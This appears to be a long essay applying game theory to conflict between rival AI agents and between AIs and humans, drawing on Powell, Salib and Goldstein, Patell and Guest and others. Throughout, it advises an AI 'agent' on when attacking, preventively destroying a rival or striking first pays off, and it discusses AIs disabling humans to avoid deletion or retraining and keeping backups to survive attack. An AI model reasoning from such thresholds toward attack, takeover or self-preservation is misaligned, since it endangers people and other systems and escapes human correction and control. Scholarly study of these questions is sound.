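Believing that war is inevitable can make it more likely. In an article on war and misperception, Jervis observes that leaders who see war as unavoidable may also see striking first as the only way to limit the destruction. If two fearful agents each reach this conclusion about the other, each has good reason to expect an attack, and their predictions of hostility will come true.

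An agent can often make waiting safer by becoming harder to destroy. If backup copies and spare computers would leave it with 0.55 instead of 0.45 after a surprise attack, it should wait at a belief of 0.68 even if an implacable rival were certain to strike. Jervis favours this kind of protection as long as it cannot also serve as a base for attack. He adds that reducing the *other* side's vulnerability can also help. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both countries would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against a first strike. A more capable agent could likewise leave its rival's backups alone, since a rival that can survive an attack has less reason to launch one out of fear.

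## If a rival keeps attacking, when should an agent stop offering cooperation?

Two agents that share a computing cluster will meet many times, so each can respond to what the other did before. Game theorists model this as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs in each round are the same as earlier: 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited.

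### What the threat of retaliation can achieve

A player may care less about later rounds than about the present one, either because it is impatient or because the game might end. The discount factor, δ, is the weight the player gives the next round relative to this one. The mathematics magazine Plus gives the example of players who roll a die to decide whether the current round is the last. If half of the possible rolls end the game, δ is 1/2.

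The harshest form of retaliation is grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting forever. A rival that defects against this strategy gains 2 immediately, getting 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, those losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, which at least cancels the gain when δ is at least 1/2. If δ is 0.9, the rival can expect 30 from cooperating and 14 from defecting, so even a selfish rival will cooperate if it believes the threat.

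Tit for tat is milder. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A rival could defect once, accept one round of punishment and go back to cooperating. It would gain 2 now and lose 3 in the next round, so tit for tat deters this only if δ is at least 2/3.

These threats stop working if both players know which round is the last. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round, so neither can gain by cooperating in the round before it, and so on back to the beginning. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) notes that people don't behave this way in experiments. They cooperate more at the start when the game is longer, and less as the end approaches.

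Repeated interaction doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008) describes the folk theorem, under which patient players can be in equilibrium while cooperating in any fraction of rounds, from none to all. A rival that defects every round may therefore be responding sensibly to an agent it expects to defect every round too.

### Mistakes and feuds

Real agents sometimes defect by accident. If each of two grim-trigger players does so in 1 percent of rounds, their cooperation will more likely than not have broken down for good by the 35th round. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that after defecting against a grim-trigger player, an agent can do no better than defect until the end. Deliberately testing a rival carries the same risk. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of tests for artificial agents, includes a game in which checking whether a partner is exploitable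 may provoke that partner into defecting for the rest of the episode.

The table shows what happens after player A defects by mistake in round 1. A's move comes first in each pair, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Both players use | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | D, C | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| Tit for tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Contrite tit for tat | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
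| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

After one player defects by mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. Another mistake may restore cooperation or lead to constant mutual defection. If mistakes are rare and equally likely on both sides, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations of moves and average 2.25 points each.

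Generous tit for tat can end a feud. A player using it responds to cooperation with cooperation and forgives each defection with some probability *g*. If *g* is 1/3, the chance that the feud lasts through five opportunities to retaliate is about 13 percent.

If the agent forgives too often, a rival can gain by exploiting it. A rival that defects once gains 2, then loses 3 in the next round unless the agent forgives it, which happens with probability *g*. With no discounting, the expected loss is 3(1 − *g*), so the rival doesn't gain by defecting as long as *g* is at most 1/3. Nowak and Sigmund's analysis gives the same limit for these payoffs. Frozen Evolution, an online text on evolutionary biology, reports a similar figure of 30 percent for the strategy they described in 1992. If δ is 0.9, the later punishment counts for less, and the limit falls to about 0.26.

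Rand, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2008), in *Direct reciprocity with costly punishment*, found that generous tit for tat still prevails when players can also pay to punish each other. But generous players may need less forgiving ones to clear the way before they can become established, according to Discover magazine's account of Nowak and Sigmund's work. That finding concerns whole populations, but it gives an agent some reason to be firm with an unfamiliar rival before being generous.

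Contrite tit for tat lets a player make up for its own mistake. If player A defects by mistake in round 1, it cooperates in round 2 while player B retaliates, and both cooperate again in round 3. This works only if they agree about what happened. If B mistakes A's cooperation for an attack, B will retaliate and A will see an unprovoked attack. Both can then end up in the same feud as ordinary tit-for-tat players, each convinced that the other started it. Two AI agents could reduce this danger by keeping a shared log that neither can alter.

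*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) lists win-stay, lose-shift as another way of encouraging cooperation. A player using it repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and otherwise switches. The strategy recovers quickly from mistakes but does badly against a rival that always defects, because it cooperates every other round and averages 0.5 while the rival averages 3.

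### How long to keep offering

An agent that forgives everything gets 0 in every round against a rival that always defects, while the rival gets 5. Even a rival that would have cooperated to avoid retaliation has reason to defect against such an agent. Generous tit for tat limits the damage by forgiving only a fraction *g* of defections. With *g* at 1/3, the agent averages about 0.67 per round against a constant defector, compared with 1 if it never cooperated.

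The agent can also stop cooperating but occasionally offer to resume. Suppose both sides are now defecting and δ is 0.9. To restore cooperation with a tit-for-tat player, the agent must cooperate for two rounds, because the rival will not respond until the second. If the rival ignores the offer, the agent loses 1 in each of the two rounds, or 1.9 in total after discounting. If the rival responds, the agent loses 1 at first and then gains 2 in every later round, for a net gain of 17 after discounting. The offer is worth making if the chance of a response is above about 10 percent.

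An agent that can safely endure a hostile rival should keep offering cooperation until it is about 90 percent sure that its offers will fail. The offers can be infrequent, and the agent should make fewer as the rival ignores more of them. The calculation changes if cooperating for two rounds would expose the agent to a fatal attack, or if the agent has a better alternative than continued mutual defection.

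### Leaving the rival or destroying it

The standard repeated prisoner's dilemma forces both players to keep meeting. Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, call this unrealistic and let players end their association. They find that the option to leave makes cooperation more likely if the payoff for living alone is neither too high nor too low. An AI agent that could move its work to another cluster might escape a hostile rival without fighting it.

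A more dangerous option is to destroy the rival. Retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim survives to retaliate, so a successful attack removes the threat that sustained cooperation. Suppose the agent and its rival are cooperating, each gets 3 a round, and δ is 0.9. If the agent attacks, it gets 5 in that round. After that, it gets 4 a round as the sole survivor if the attack succeeds, or 1 a round if it fails.

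If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, attacking is worth 5 + 9(4*p* + 1 − *p*), or 14 + 27*p*. Cooperation is worth 30, so attacking is better if *p* is above about 0.59. If trade raises the shared payoff to 4, cooperation is worth 40 and the threshold rises to about 0.96. The table gives the threshold for other values.

| Shared payoff per round | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
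| 3 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 3.5 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.96 | More than 0.99 |

If δ is 0.9, an agent with the running example's 0.7 chance of victory would attack at a shared payoff of 3 but not at 3.5. The weaker rival could also make peace more attractive by accepting less. An attack is worth 32.9 to the agent, so it would prefer peace if it received at least 3.3 a round, which would leave the rival with 2.7.

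Attacking looks much more attractive if the two sides are already defecting against each other, because continued mutual defection is worth only 10. Suppose an attack on an alert rival brings the agent 1 in the first round instead of 5, and a failed attack leaves it no worse off than before. Attacking is then worth 10 + 27*p*, which is better than mutual defection if the attack has any chance of success. Even if the rival would destroy the agent after a failed attack, leaving it with 0 from then on, attacking is better when *p* is above 0.25.

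An agent that wrongly gives up on cooperation may therefore start an avoidable war. It can reduce this risk by offering cooperation before it attacks. If an attack has a 0.3 chance of success and failure brings no further loss, attacking immediately has an expected value of 18.1. Offering cooperation for two rounds, and attacking only if the rival ignores the offer, has an expected value of 27 if the rival responds and about 14.7 if it doesn't. The agent should therefore make the offer if the chance of a response is above 28 percent, provided that the delay doesn't give the rival an opening.

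### Replacing one conflict with many trades

Law could make coexistence more valuable. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their argument concerns humans and AIs with conflicting goals, but much of it also applies to two AIs.

Current law lets an AI's owner delete or retrain it at will, and the authorities would support the owner if the AI resisted. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would therefore have reason to disable humans before they could disable it. They model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0.

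Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects humans to delete it. An agent has the same problem if it has convinced its rival that it will destroy the rival no matter what the rival does, because it can't threaten anything worse.

Humans could instead promise not to delete the AI. In one version of the model, they exploit its labour but treat it well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to it, more than the 1,000 it would get by rebelling. Humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to make both sides better off than under those alternatives. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that humans would keep such promises, because humans would lose whatever the AI gained from them.

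The two sides also could not sign a contract not to attack each other, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary trades, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. Without a contract, the buyer would do best to take the design and keep the computing time, so the trade is itself a small Prisoner's Dilemma. If a court would make the buyer pay damages and legal costs, cheating would be worth 2 instead of 5, and honest trade would be worth 3. Each completed trade leaves both sides able to trade again, and after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

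This total leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade is worth 3 and δ is the discount factor between one trade and the next, the total can never exceed 3/(1 − δ), which is 30 when δ is 0.9 and 3,000 when it is 0.999. No number of trades can be worth more than conquest unless δ is above 0.9994. Because δ covers only the time between trades, two parties that traded ten times a day could meet this condition even if they cared little about the following year. But each would then earn almost 11,000 a year from trade, more than twice the value of conquest. The argument depends on trade being that productive, which Salib and Goldstein think it could be.

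They also assume that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. In a three-round example, two parties that always cooperate each earn 4 a round, or 12 altogether, while an attacker gets 10 in total. But if the attacker could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the last round would leave it with 18. Past trade therefore doesn't protect a rival. An agent deciding whether to attack should compare the value of attacking with the value of the trades still to come.

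Even if future trade is worth more than conquest, fear can cause a war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their trading game is a stag hunt. With their payoffs, an agent prefers trading only if it is 99.9 percent sure that its rival will not attack when continued trade is worth 5,001, 50 percent sure when it is worth 6,000, and about 17 percent sure when it is worth 10,000. Greater gains from trade make an agent more willing to keep trading with a rival whose intentions are uncertain.

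Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The results suggest that commerce can reduce hostility between people, but in neither case could one side expect to eliminate the other easily.

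Two AIs might not need courts for every exchange. Interviewing Salib in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan (2025) suggests that reputation could make small, repeated trades reliable. Salib agrees that reputation helps a lot, especially between parties that deal with each other often, but thinks complex economies need law to support agreements between strangers. Two agents sharing a cluster are closer to the case where reputation works well. If one of them could destroy the other, though, its reputation would restrain it only if it still needed someone else's trust.

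### When the stronger side does not need to trade

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not protect humans from an AI that could defeat them with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from their work. Their proposal applies to moderately powerful AIs, which could threaten humans but would face real risks in a war.

They argue that even an AI far more capable than humans could benefit from trading with them. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. She still hires the accountant, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI short of computer chips might similarly pay humans to maintain its servers, because humans don't need advanced chips to live. If it were short of energy instead, it might prefer to take the energy that humans need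 to survive.

This defence is weaker when both sides are AIs, because they are likely to need the same chips and electricity. Suppose the stronger AI could do ten units of work with an hour on a chip and the weaker AI could do four. The stronger AI would gain more by taking over the chip than by buying the weaker AI's work. The weaker AI would have to offer something the stronger one could not easily replace, such as private data or access to customers who trust it.

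Other agents might also give the stronger AI reason to leave its rival alone. AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) presents the argument that AIs would not kill or rob humans because that would undermine a property system the AIs themselves value. If they let one owner lose everything, they might fear being next. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi acknowledges that this would not restrain a single AI that had quickly surpassed everyone else, because it would not need the existing economy and there would be no other agents to alarm. The argument also fails if powerful AIs can agree on a new system that protects only themselves and would gain more than they lose by switching to it.

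### Whether enforcement can last

A contract protects the weaker side only while someone can enforce it against the stronger. Salib and Goldstein recognise that neither humans nor AIs can credibly promise not to seize or destroy the courts. They add that an AI could use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer feared war or needed to trade. Trade would then have delayed the conflict but made it worse for humans.

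The same thing could happen in the repeated game. If trade increased an agent's chance of destroying its rival from 0.5 to 0.7 while the shared payoff stayed at 3, that chance would pass the threshold of 0.59. A rival that foresaw this change would have less reason to trade.

Salib and Goldstein suggest slowing such a change by revoking the rights of AIs that improve their own capabilities without human oversight or invest in weapons. These rules would need an enforcer that the AIs could not overpower. Salib and Goldstein also suggest that humans strengthen their own defences, which need not be perfect. A system that could shut down some copies of an AI, or stop the production of advanced chips after an attack, would make victory less valuable. In the repeated game, if the rival could reduce the survivor's payoff from 4 to 3.5, attacking would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were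 above 0.71. An agent with a 0.7 chance would then narrowly prefer to keep cooperating.

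## Does a stronger agent have reason to strike first?

In the repeated game, the agent's chance of destroying its rival was the same in every round. In practice, one side may be catching up or pulling ahead. A stronger agent whose lead is shrinking may consider a preventive attack, striking now because it expects the balance of power to worsen. Whether such an attack is rational depends more on how fast power is shifting and what the rival can credibly promise than on how hostile the rival is.

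### When a lead is about to shrink

In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell explains how two fully informed sides can go to war because one is growing stronger. In a simple case, the two sides divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war lowers each side's total payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes the prize in both periods. The stronger side, or leader, would win a war in the first period with probability 0.9, but in the second with probability 0.5, because its rival will have caught up.

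War today is worth 2 × 0.9 − 0.1, or 1.7, to the leader. To avoid war, the rival can hand over all of today's prize, which is worth 1. It can also promise a share of tomorrow's prize, but it could get 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4, by fighting tomorrow, so the leader has no reason to believe it would settle for less. The leader can therefore count on at most 0.6 tomorrow and 1.6 in total, so it does better by attacking today for 1.7.

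The war leaves both sides worse off than a deal would, but they cannot enforce one. The rival expects only 0.1 from the war. A deal that gave the leader 1.8 over the two periods and the rival 0.2 would be better for both, but the rival would have to accept 0.2 tomorrow, when it could fight for 0.4. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides would prefer a guarantee to a war, but they know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising side is dominant.

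If the leader's chance of winning falls only to 0.7, the rival could get just 0.2 by fighting tomorrow, so the leader can count on as much as 0.8. Peace is then worth up to 1.8 to the leader, and it has no reason to attack. It has a reason only if its chance of winning will fall below 0.6. Powell's general result is that war follows when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. The surplus here is 0.2. A fall to 0.5 raises what the rival can secure by fighting from 0.1 to 0.4, an increase of 0.3, which exceeds the surplus. A fall to 0.7 raises it only to 0.2, an increase of 0.1.

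By this calculation, a leader may have reason to attack a rival that isn't hostile, even one that has made no threats and sincerely intends to be generous later. The leader attacks because the rival will be able to demand more and can't bind itself not to. An attack by a declining power is therefore weak evidence that the power is implacable, since it may have rejected only deals that nobody could enforce.

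Peace is worth 1.8 only if the leader gets the best possible terms tomorrow. In one version of Powell's model, the rising side makes all the offers, and the declining side gets only what it could win by fighting. After a fall to 0.7, the leader would get 0.6. Peace would then be worth 1.6, so the leader would attack after all.

A longer future also makes peace harder, because victory today settles every later period. With ten periods instead of two, war is worth 8.9 to the leader, and it would attack if its chance of winning were about to fall below 0.87 and stay there. This assumes that the cost of war is 0.1 however much is at stake. In Powell's own model, fighting destroys a fraction of all future benefits. If that fraction were a tenth, the threshold for attacking would drop to about 0.77.

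### What the rival can do about it

A rising rival that wants peace can try to offer more today. Powell notes that loans or foreign aid would help, because the rival can't otherwise offer more than it has. In the first example, a loan of slightly more than 0.1 would let it offer the stronger agent more than that agent expects to get from war.

The rival could also limit its own growth. If it did so enough that the leader's chance of winning fell only to 0.65, peace could be worth 1.75 to the leader, and the rival would keep 0.25 instead of the 0.1 it could expect from war. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) asks why rising states do not always do this, given that states often accept demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes to avoid war. One obstacle is that the leader must be able to check the limit and trust that it will last. This may be especially difficult with AI agents,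 because one might become much stronger overnight by installing a new model. Two AIs might instead merge into a single agent, so that neither had to rely on the other's promise.

Powell doubts that shifts larger than the bargaining surplus are common. A side that suffers a setback can offset part of it by spending more on weapons. His strongest statistical evidence comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power adopt rules that make their policies harder to change. He admits that this is weak evidence about places without strong institutions, and he says it is an open question how important shifting power is as a cause of conflict.

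Goldstein gives reasons to expect larger shifts in power when AI is involved. AI systems sometimes gain abilities suddenly as developers train them with more data and computing power, and systems that help improve their successors could speed this up. He argues that sudden jumps are more dangerous than steady growth because rational parties may still be able to bargain through a gradual change. The two sides may also be bargaining over power itself. If humans let an AI improve itself even slightly, it can bargain from a stronger position next time. Two AIs negotiating over who gets the next upgrade would face the same problem.

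A leader that doesn't attack may still hold its rival back. In another of Powell's models, a ruling faction can make an investment that enlarges the future prize but reduces its chance of staying in power. Suppose the investment is free, raises the prize from 1 to 1.2, and lowers that chance from 0.9 to 0.7. The faction expects a payoff of 0.84 if it invests and 0.9 if it doesn't, so it refuses. A leading AI could turn down profitable joint projects for the same reason, and its rival could easily mistake the refusal for hostility.

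Shifting power might also explain why some conflicts last so long. According to research by Fearon that Powell cites, a quarter of civil wars last a decade or more, and Fearon finds it hard to believe that the two sides still misjudge each other after years of fighting. They may keep fighting because neither can trust any settlement. But Powell also conjectures that if rivals that can be satisfied tend to settle early, a long war gives an agent some evidence that its remaining rival can't be satisfied with anything the agent is able or willing to promise.

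### When the lead is growing

A more capable AI may expect to pull further ahead, perhaps because it is better at improving itself. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a conflict is 0.7 today and will be 0.9 tomorrow. The leader can demand more by waiting, so the shift gives it no reason to attack, but it does give its rival a motive for a preventive attack.

Over two periods, the leader can remove that motive. War today is worth 2 × 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.5, to the rival, and the leader can give it that much from today's prize. Over ten periods, war is worth 2.9 to the rival. The leader can give up all of today's prize, but it can't credibly promise the rival more than 1 over the next nine periods, because by then the leader could get 8 of the 9 by fighting. Peace is worth at most 2 to the rival, so it attacks, even though it will probably lose. The leader may take an attack by a much weaker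 rival as proof that the rival will never coexist, when the cause is the leader's own growth.

A leader that foresees such an attack may want to strike first. This would be a pre-emptive attack, one made in the belief that the rival is about to attack. Suppose surprise adds 0.15 to the attacker's chance of winning, whichever side attacks. If the leader's starting chance is 0.7, a first strike is worth 0.75 to the leader and 0.35 to the rival. These add up to more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies both. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) summarise Powell's explanation that not striking first lets the advantage pass to the opponent, which amounts to a large and rapid shift in power.

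With costs of 0.1 each, the bargaining range disappears only if surprise adds more than 0.1. A leader that fears a first strike can therefore restore the range by making surprise less useful, for example with backups that would survive an attack. It should also avoid preparations that look like the start of its own first strike.

### Promising restraint

The leader can also try to convince its rival that it won't abuse its growing strength. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this if advanced AI seemed likely to give it overwhelming power over other countries. Those countries might risk even nuclear war to prevent that. Under a strategy of restraint, the United States would commit not to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so.

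Patell and Guest identify two problems with such commitments. The power shift problem is that a signal must remain credible after the leader has become far stronger, when sums that seem enormous today may be trivial to it. The type shift problem is that the leader's aims may change, and the prospect of dominance may make it more aggressive. Patell and Guest then compare four kinds of costly signal, which the table applies to two AI agents.

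| Kind of signal | When the leader pays | Possible example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public promise whose breach would cost it trading partners | A dominant agent may not need partners |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Destroying some of its own chips | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Rent that it must pay on idle computers | An aggressive leader would pay too |
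| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | A deposit held by a third party | The deposit must exceed the gain from betrayal |

Suppose that the leader will be able to gain 0.5 tomorrow by seizing its rival's share. If it destroys chips worth 0.3 today, it will have just as much reason to seize the share tomorrow. An aggressive leader will give up the 0.3 at least as willingly as a restrained one, because it expects to take everything later and so has more to gain from avoiding a war today. A deposit of 0.6, held by a third party and forfeited if the leader seizes the share, would make the seizure a losing move. Patell and Guest consider such reducible costs among the more promising signals, but they warn that the gains from overwhelming power might exceed any practical deposit. The third party must also be able to keep the deposit out of the leader's hands.

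A more ambitious approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, is to make betrayal impossible. The United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to overpower other countries, or that refuse to use them. Its adversaries would have to verify that the known systems were safe and that no others existed. The guarantee would also have to hold when one generation of AI helped build the next. Patell and Guest point out that locking in an AI's behaviour this way would be risky, since developers may need to correct its goals and someone could use the same method to lock in bad ones.

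Developers could take the more modest step of writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, which define how they intend an AI to behave. This would send a signal even if it were fairly easy to get around. They could also specify that their agents should leave rival agents able to function, though training does not always produce the specified behaviour.

Restraint becomes easier when the rival is uncertain. Patell and Guest note that other countries may doubt that AI will bring overwhelming power, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that it would use it against them. A commitment to restraint only has to reduce their fear enough to keep them from attacking. In the ten-period example, the leader would give the rival at most 3.1 in total, or 0.31 a period, to avoid war today. If the leader betrayed the rival after one period, the rival would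 end up with only about 1.1. Since war is worth 2.9 to the rival, it should accept the deal only if it is about 90 percent sure that the leader will keep its word. If it sees only an even chance that the leader's advantage will grow, it needs to be just 80 percent sure of the leader's intentions.

The power shift problem applies unchanged to AI agents. The type shift problem also applies, since developers can retrain their agents, but one AI might be able to inspect another's code, whereas no state can inspect the minds of another state's future leaders. Patell and Guest say the technology for verifying claims about AI systems is still immature. Motives also differ, because the United States wants to reassure countries that could do it terrible harm, while a leading AI whose rival could barely damage it has much less reason to offer reassurance, however badly the rival needs it.

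### Whether the leader could win in time

So far, the leader's chance of winning has been taken as given. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask what would determine it if the first powerful AI wanted to disable the second. In their lag-attack-defence model, an attack succeeds if the rival has not yet completed its defences and fails otherwise. Only one AI remains if the time needed to prepare an attack is shorter than the rival's lag plus the time it needs to build its defences.

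In one example, an attack takes 100 units of time to prepare, a defence takes 50, and the rival starts 51 units after the leader. The attack is ready at time 100 and the defence at time 101, so the leader wins by one unit. Suppose that scarce resources make both preparations take 50% longer. The attack is then ready at time 150 and the defence at time 126, so both AIs survive. To survive, the rival needs a defence that takes less time to prepare than the attack, by a margin greater than its lag. If the lag is longer than the attack time, even an instant defence comes too late.

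In the simplest version of the model, the leader attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it weigh the risks. If victory is worth 1 to the leader, failure is worth 0, and it puts its chance of success at 0.92, it attacks unless peace is worth more than 0.92. If failure would leave it no worse off than peace, it attacks if it has any chance of success. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making failure worse for the attacker, for instance by ensuring that many AIs trade with one another and could cut it off. They also suggest giving AIs goals that sole control would do little to advance, such as goals with diminishing returns.

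Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume throughout that bargaining cannot avert the conflict. This is a large assumption, because even a leader certain to win would lose 0.1 by fighting over a single prize worth 1, so it would prefer a settlement that gave it more than 0.9. We can use the model to work out when a rival is at the leader's mercy, but not when the leader would gain by destroying it.

Powell's argument partly defends the assumption. In the example with a lag of 51, the leader's opportunity lasts for one day. After that, the rival is safe and has no reason to keep making concessions for protection. In the two-period case, a leader that was sure to win today could get 1.9 from war. Even if the rival surrendered the whole of today's prize, the leader would accept peace only if it expected the rival to keep no more than 0.1 tomorrow. A shift this abrupt could make bargaining fail, but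 a slower one might not.

In a later version of the model, the rival can attack too. If the leader is building defences, the rival's attack succeeds only if its lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. With a lag of 51 days, an attack time of 20 and a defence time of 100, the rival is ready on day 71, but the leader's defences aren't ready until day 100. When attack is so much quicker than defence, even a large lead doesn't make it safe to wait.

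### Whether attack is easier than defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that attack will be quicker than defence, at least in computer security. If a system has a hundred flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is a 99 percent chance that the attacker's flaw is still open. But a defender with enough resources could find and repair almost all of them. Following Garfinkel and Dafoe, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore say the balance may favour attackers when both sides invest little and shift towards defenders as both invest more. They suggest that developers repair flaws in advance to give later AIs a head start.

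The online essay *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* makes the case for acting before a dangerous rival exists. It examines Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that someone must perform a "pivotal act", such as destroying the world's advanced AI chips, to stop others from building an AI that would kill everyone. The essay calls this pre-emptive, but in the sense used here it would be a preventive attack, since the dangerous AI would not yet be about to strike.

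According to the essay, the argument for striking first requires a weapon that is cheap or easy to develop in secret. The weapon must also either favour attackers over defenders or let a slightly more intelligent side defeat one with far more resources. Nuclear weapons strongly favour attackers, but they need scarce uranium and complex facilities, so governments have limited their spread to about nine countries. If defence were easier and no AI were far ahead, a large group of AIs could protect one another and punish any attacker.

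The essay nevertheless concludes that the conditions for a strike will probably hold, because an attacker can choose any method and needs only one that favours attack, while the defender must be ready for all of them. New technology also keeps changing the balance between attack and defence, so a period in which defence is easier might not last.

One reader objected that, by this reasoning, Russia should have easily defeated Ukraine. The essay replies that Russia wanted to conquer Ukraine, not annihilate it, which it could have done with nuclear weapons, and that we may mostly remember evenly matched conflicts because very uneven ones are short or never begin. Neither reply fully answers the objection. Like Russia, an AI that wants its rival's computers, data or customers is better off if they survive. The argument from choice of method is strongest for an attacker that wants only to eliminate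 a future competitor and doesn't care what it destroys.

Even if a stronger agent can easily carry out one attack, attacking may not be safe. The agent must disable every copy of its rival and escape retaliation from anyone else who feels threatened. It may know of a flaw in its rival's defences without knowing whether the rival has a hidden backup.

### Would a far stronger AI negotiate at all?

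Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI training company Mechanize, is more hopeful. Discussing *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, he argues that AIs would probably compromise with humans, because war usually takes more resources and carries more risk than trade when the parties are rational, well informed and able to negotiate. He thinks this has little to do with their values, since a simple economic model can assume that people care nothing for strangers' goals without predicting that strangers will go to war. He accepts that a war could start if humans greatly overestimated their chances, but doesn't consider this the default outcome.

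A critic of Barnett grants that an AI with goals opposed to ours might negotiate, but argues that it would have no reason to offer more than it would lose by exterminating us. We would need a lot to live on. At the population density of Bangladesh, people would occupy roughly a twentieth of the world's land, not counting farms and factories. If the AI wanted to expand into space, it would also value resources most at the beginning, because any delay would permanently reduce what it could reach. For the AI to lose as much by exterminating us as by feeding everyone, humans might have to threaten damage that they could not inflict.

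Barnett and his critic disagree more about what bargaining would achieve than about whether it is possible. Both views are consistent with a bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Such deals can exist even when one side is much stronger, but they may leave the weaker side almost nothing.

The critic's point about subsistence may be less serious for a weaker AI than for humanity. An AI might survive on a few chips, or as stored data that the leader agreed to run from time to time. A settlement that gave it a thousandth of the available computing power could still count as coexistence, provided it kept some ability to pursue its goals. The leader would give up little in such a settlement, but could easily revoke it. The critic suggests that humans might hold some means of destroying resources if the AI broke its word. A weaker AI would need a similar safeguard,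 and the leader would have reason to remove that safeguard as soon as it could.

### Von Neumann and the Soviet Union

The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957) recounts that after the Second World War he urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviets could develop their own. He still held this view after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. In 1950 he remarked, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

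Game theorists at the RAND Corporation and Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study also expected the worst, predicting in 1950 that the Soviet Union would bomb the United States as soon as it could, according to a Los Angeles Times (1992) review of a book by William Poundstone.

According to Blair, von Neumann thought world government was inevitable because the world had become too small for nations to run their affairs independently. He also thought no one could establish it while Soviet communism dominated half the globe, so war was "not a question of whether but when". The weak step is the claim that world government was inevitable, because the two sides could still coexist as hostile states even if they could never have shared a government.

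The leader's decision to attack can depend on whether it believes war is inevitable, as von Neumann did. In the two-period example, the leader's chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.7, peace is worth up to 1.8, and war today is worth 1.7. If the rival will attack tomorrow whatever the leader does, waiting is worth at most 1.6. So the leader should strike today if it thinks the chance of such an attack is above one half.

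The United States did not attack. *Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes this partly to the diplomat George Kennan's reasoning that Stalin would take fewer risks than Hitler had, but probably more to a strong moral aversion to starting a war. The Soviet Union later built hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, but the two countries had still not fought a direct war when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

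Scholars disagree about why neither country struck first. Field accepts a view he attributes to von Neumann, that the rivalry was a one-time Prisoner's Dilemma in which a rational player would have struck first. He concludes that deterrence worked "because we are human", and not because we are entirely rational. *Explaining the Long Peace* examines his work critically. Restraint may also have been rational in a different game, because striking first became far more harmful to the attacker once each country could retaliate after a surprise attack. In the original example, where the leader's chance of winning falls to 0.5, peace becomes the better choice if the harm to the leader from attacking exceeds 0.2, even if neither side becomes more trusting.

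The outcome shows that von Neumann was wrong to think the Soviet Union could not coexist with the United States. He made this mistake despite his great ability. The physicist Hans Bethe told Blair's magazine that he had sometimes wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's indicated "a species superior to that of man". An AI much more intelligent than its rival could be just as wrong about what the rival will accept, especially if it bases its reasoning on one political arrangement that the rival would never join.

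The outcome is much weaker evidence of how dangerous it was to wait. Suppose that in 1950 one observer put the chance of nuclear war at 50 percent and another put it at 5 percent. The peace that followed was only 1.9 times as likely on the lower estimate, so it is modest evidence that the second observer was nearer the truth. It is much stronger evidence against anyone who was certain of war. The outcome also doesn't show how much harm a preventive war would have done, or whether an agent could safely wait while a rival caught up in days instead of years.

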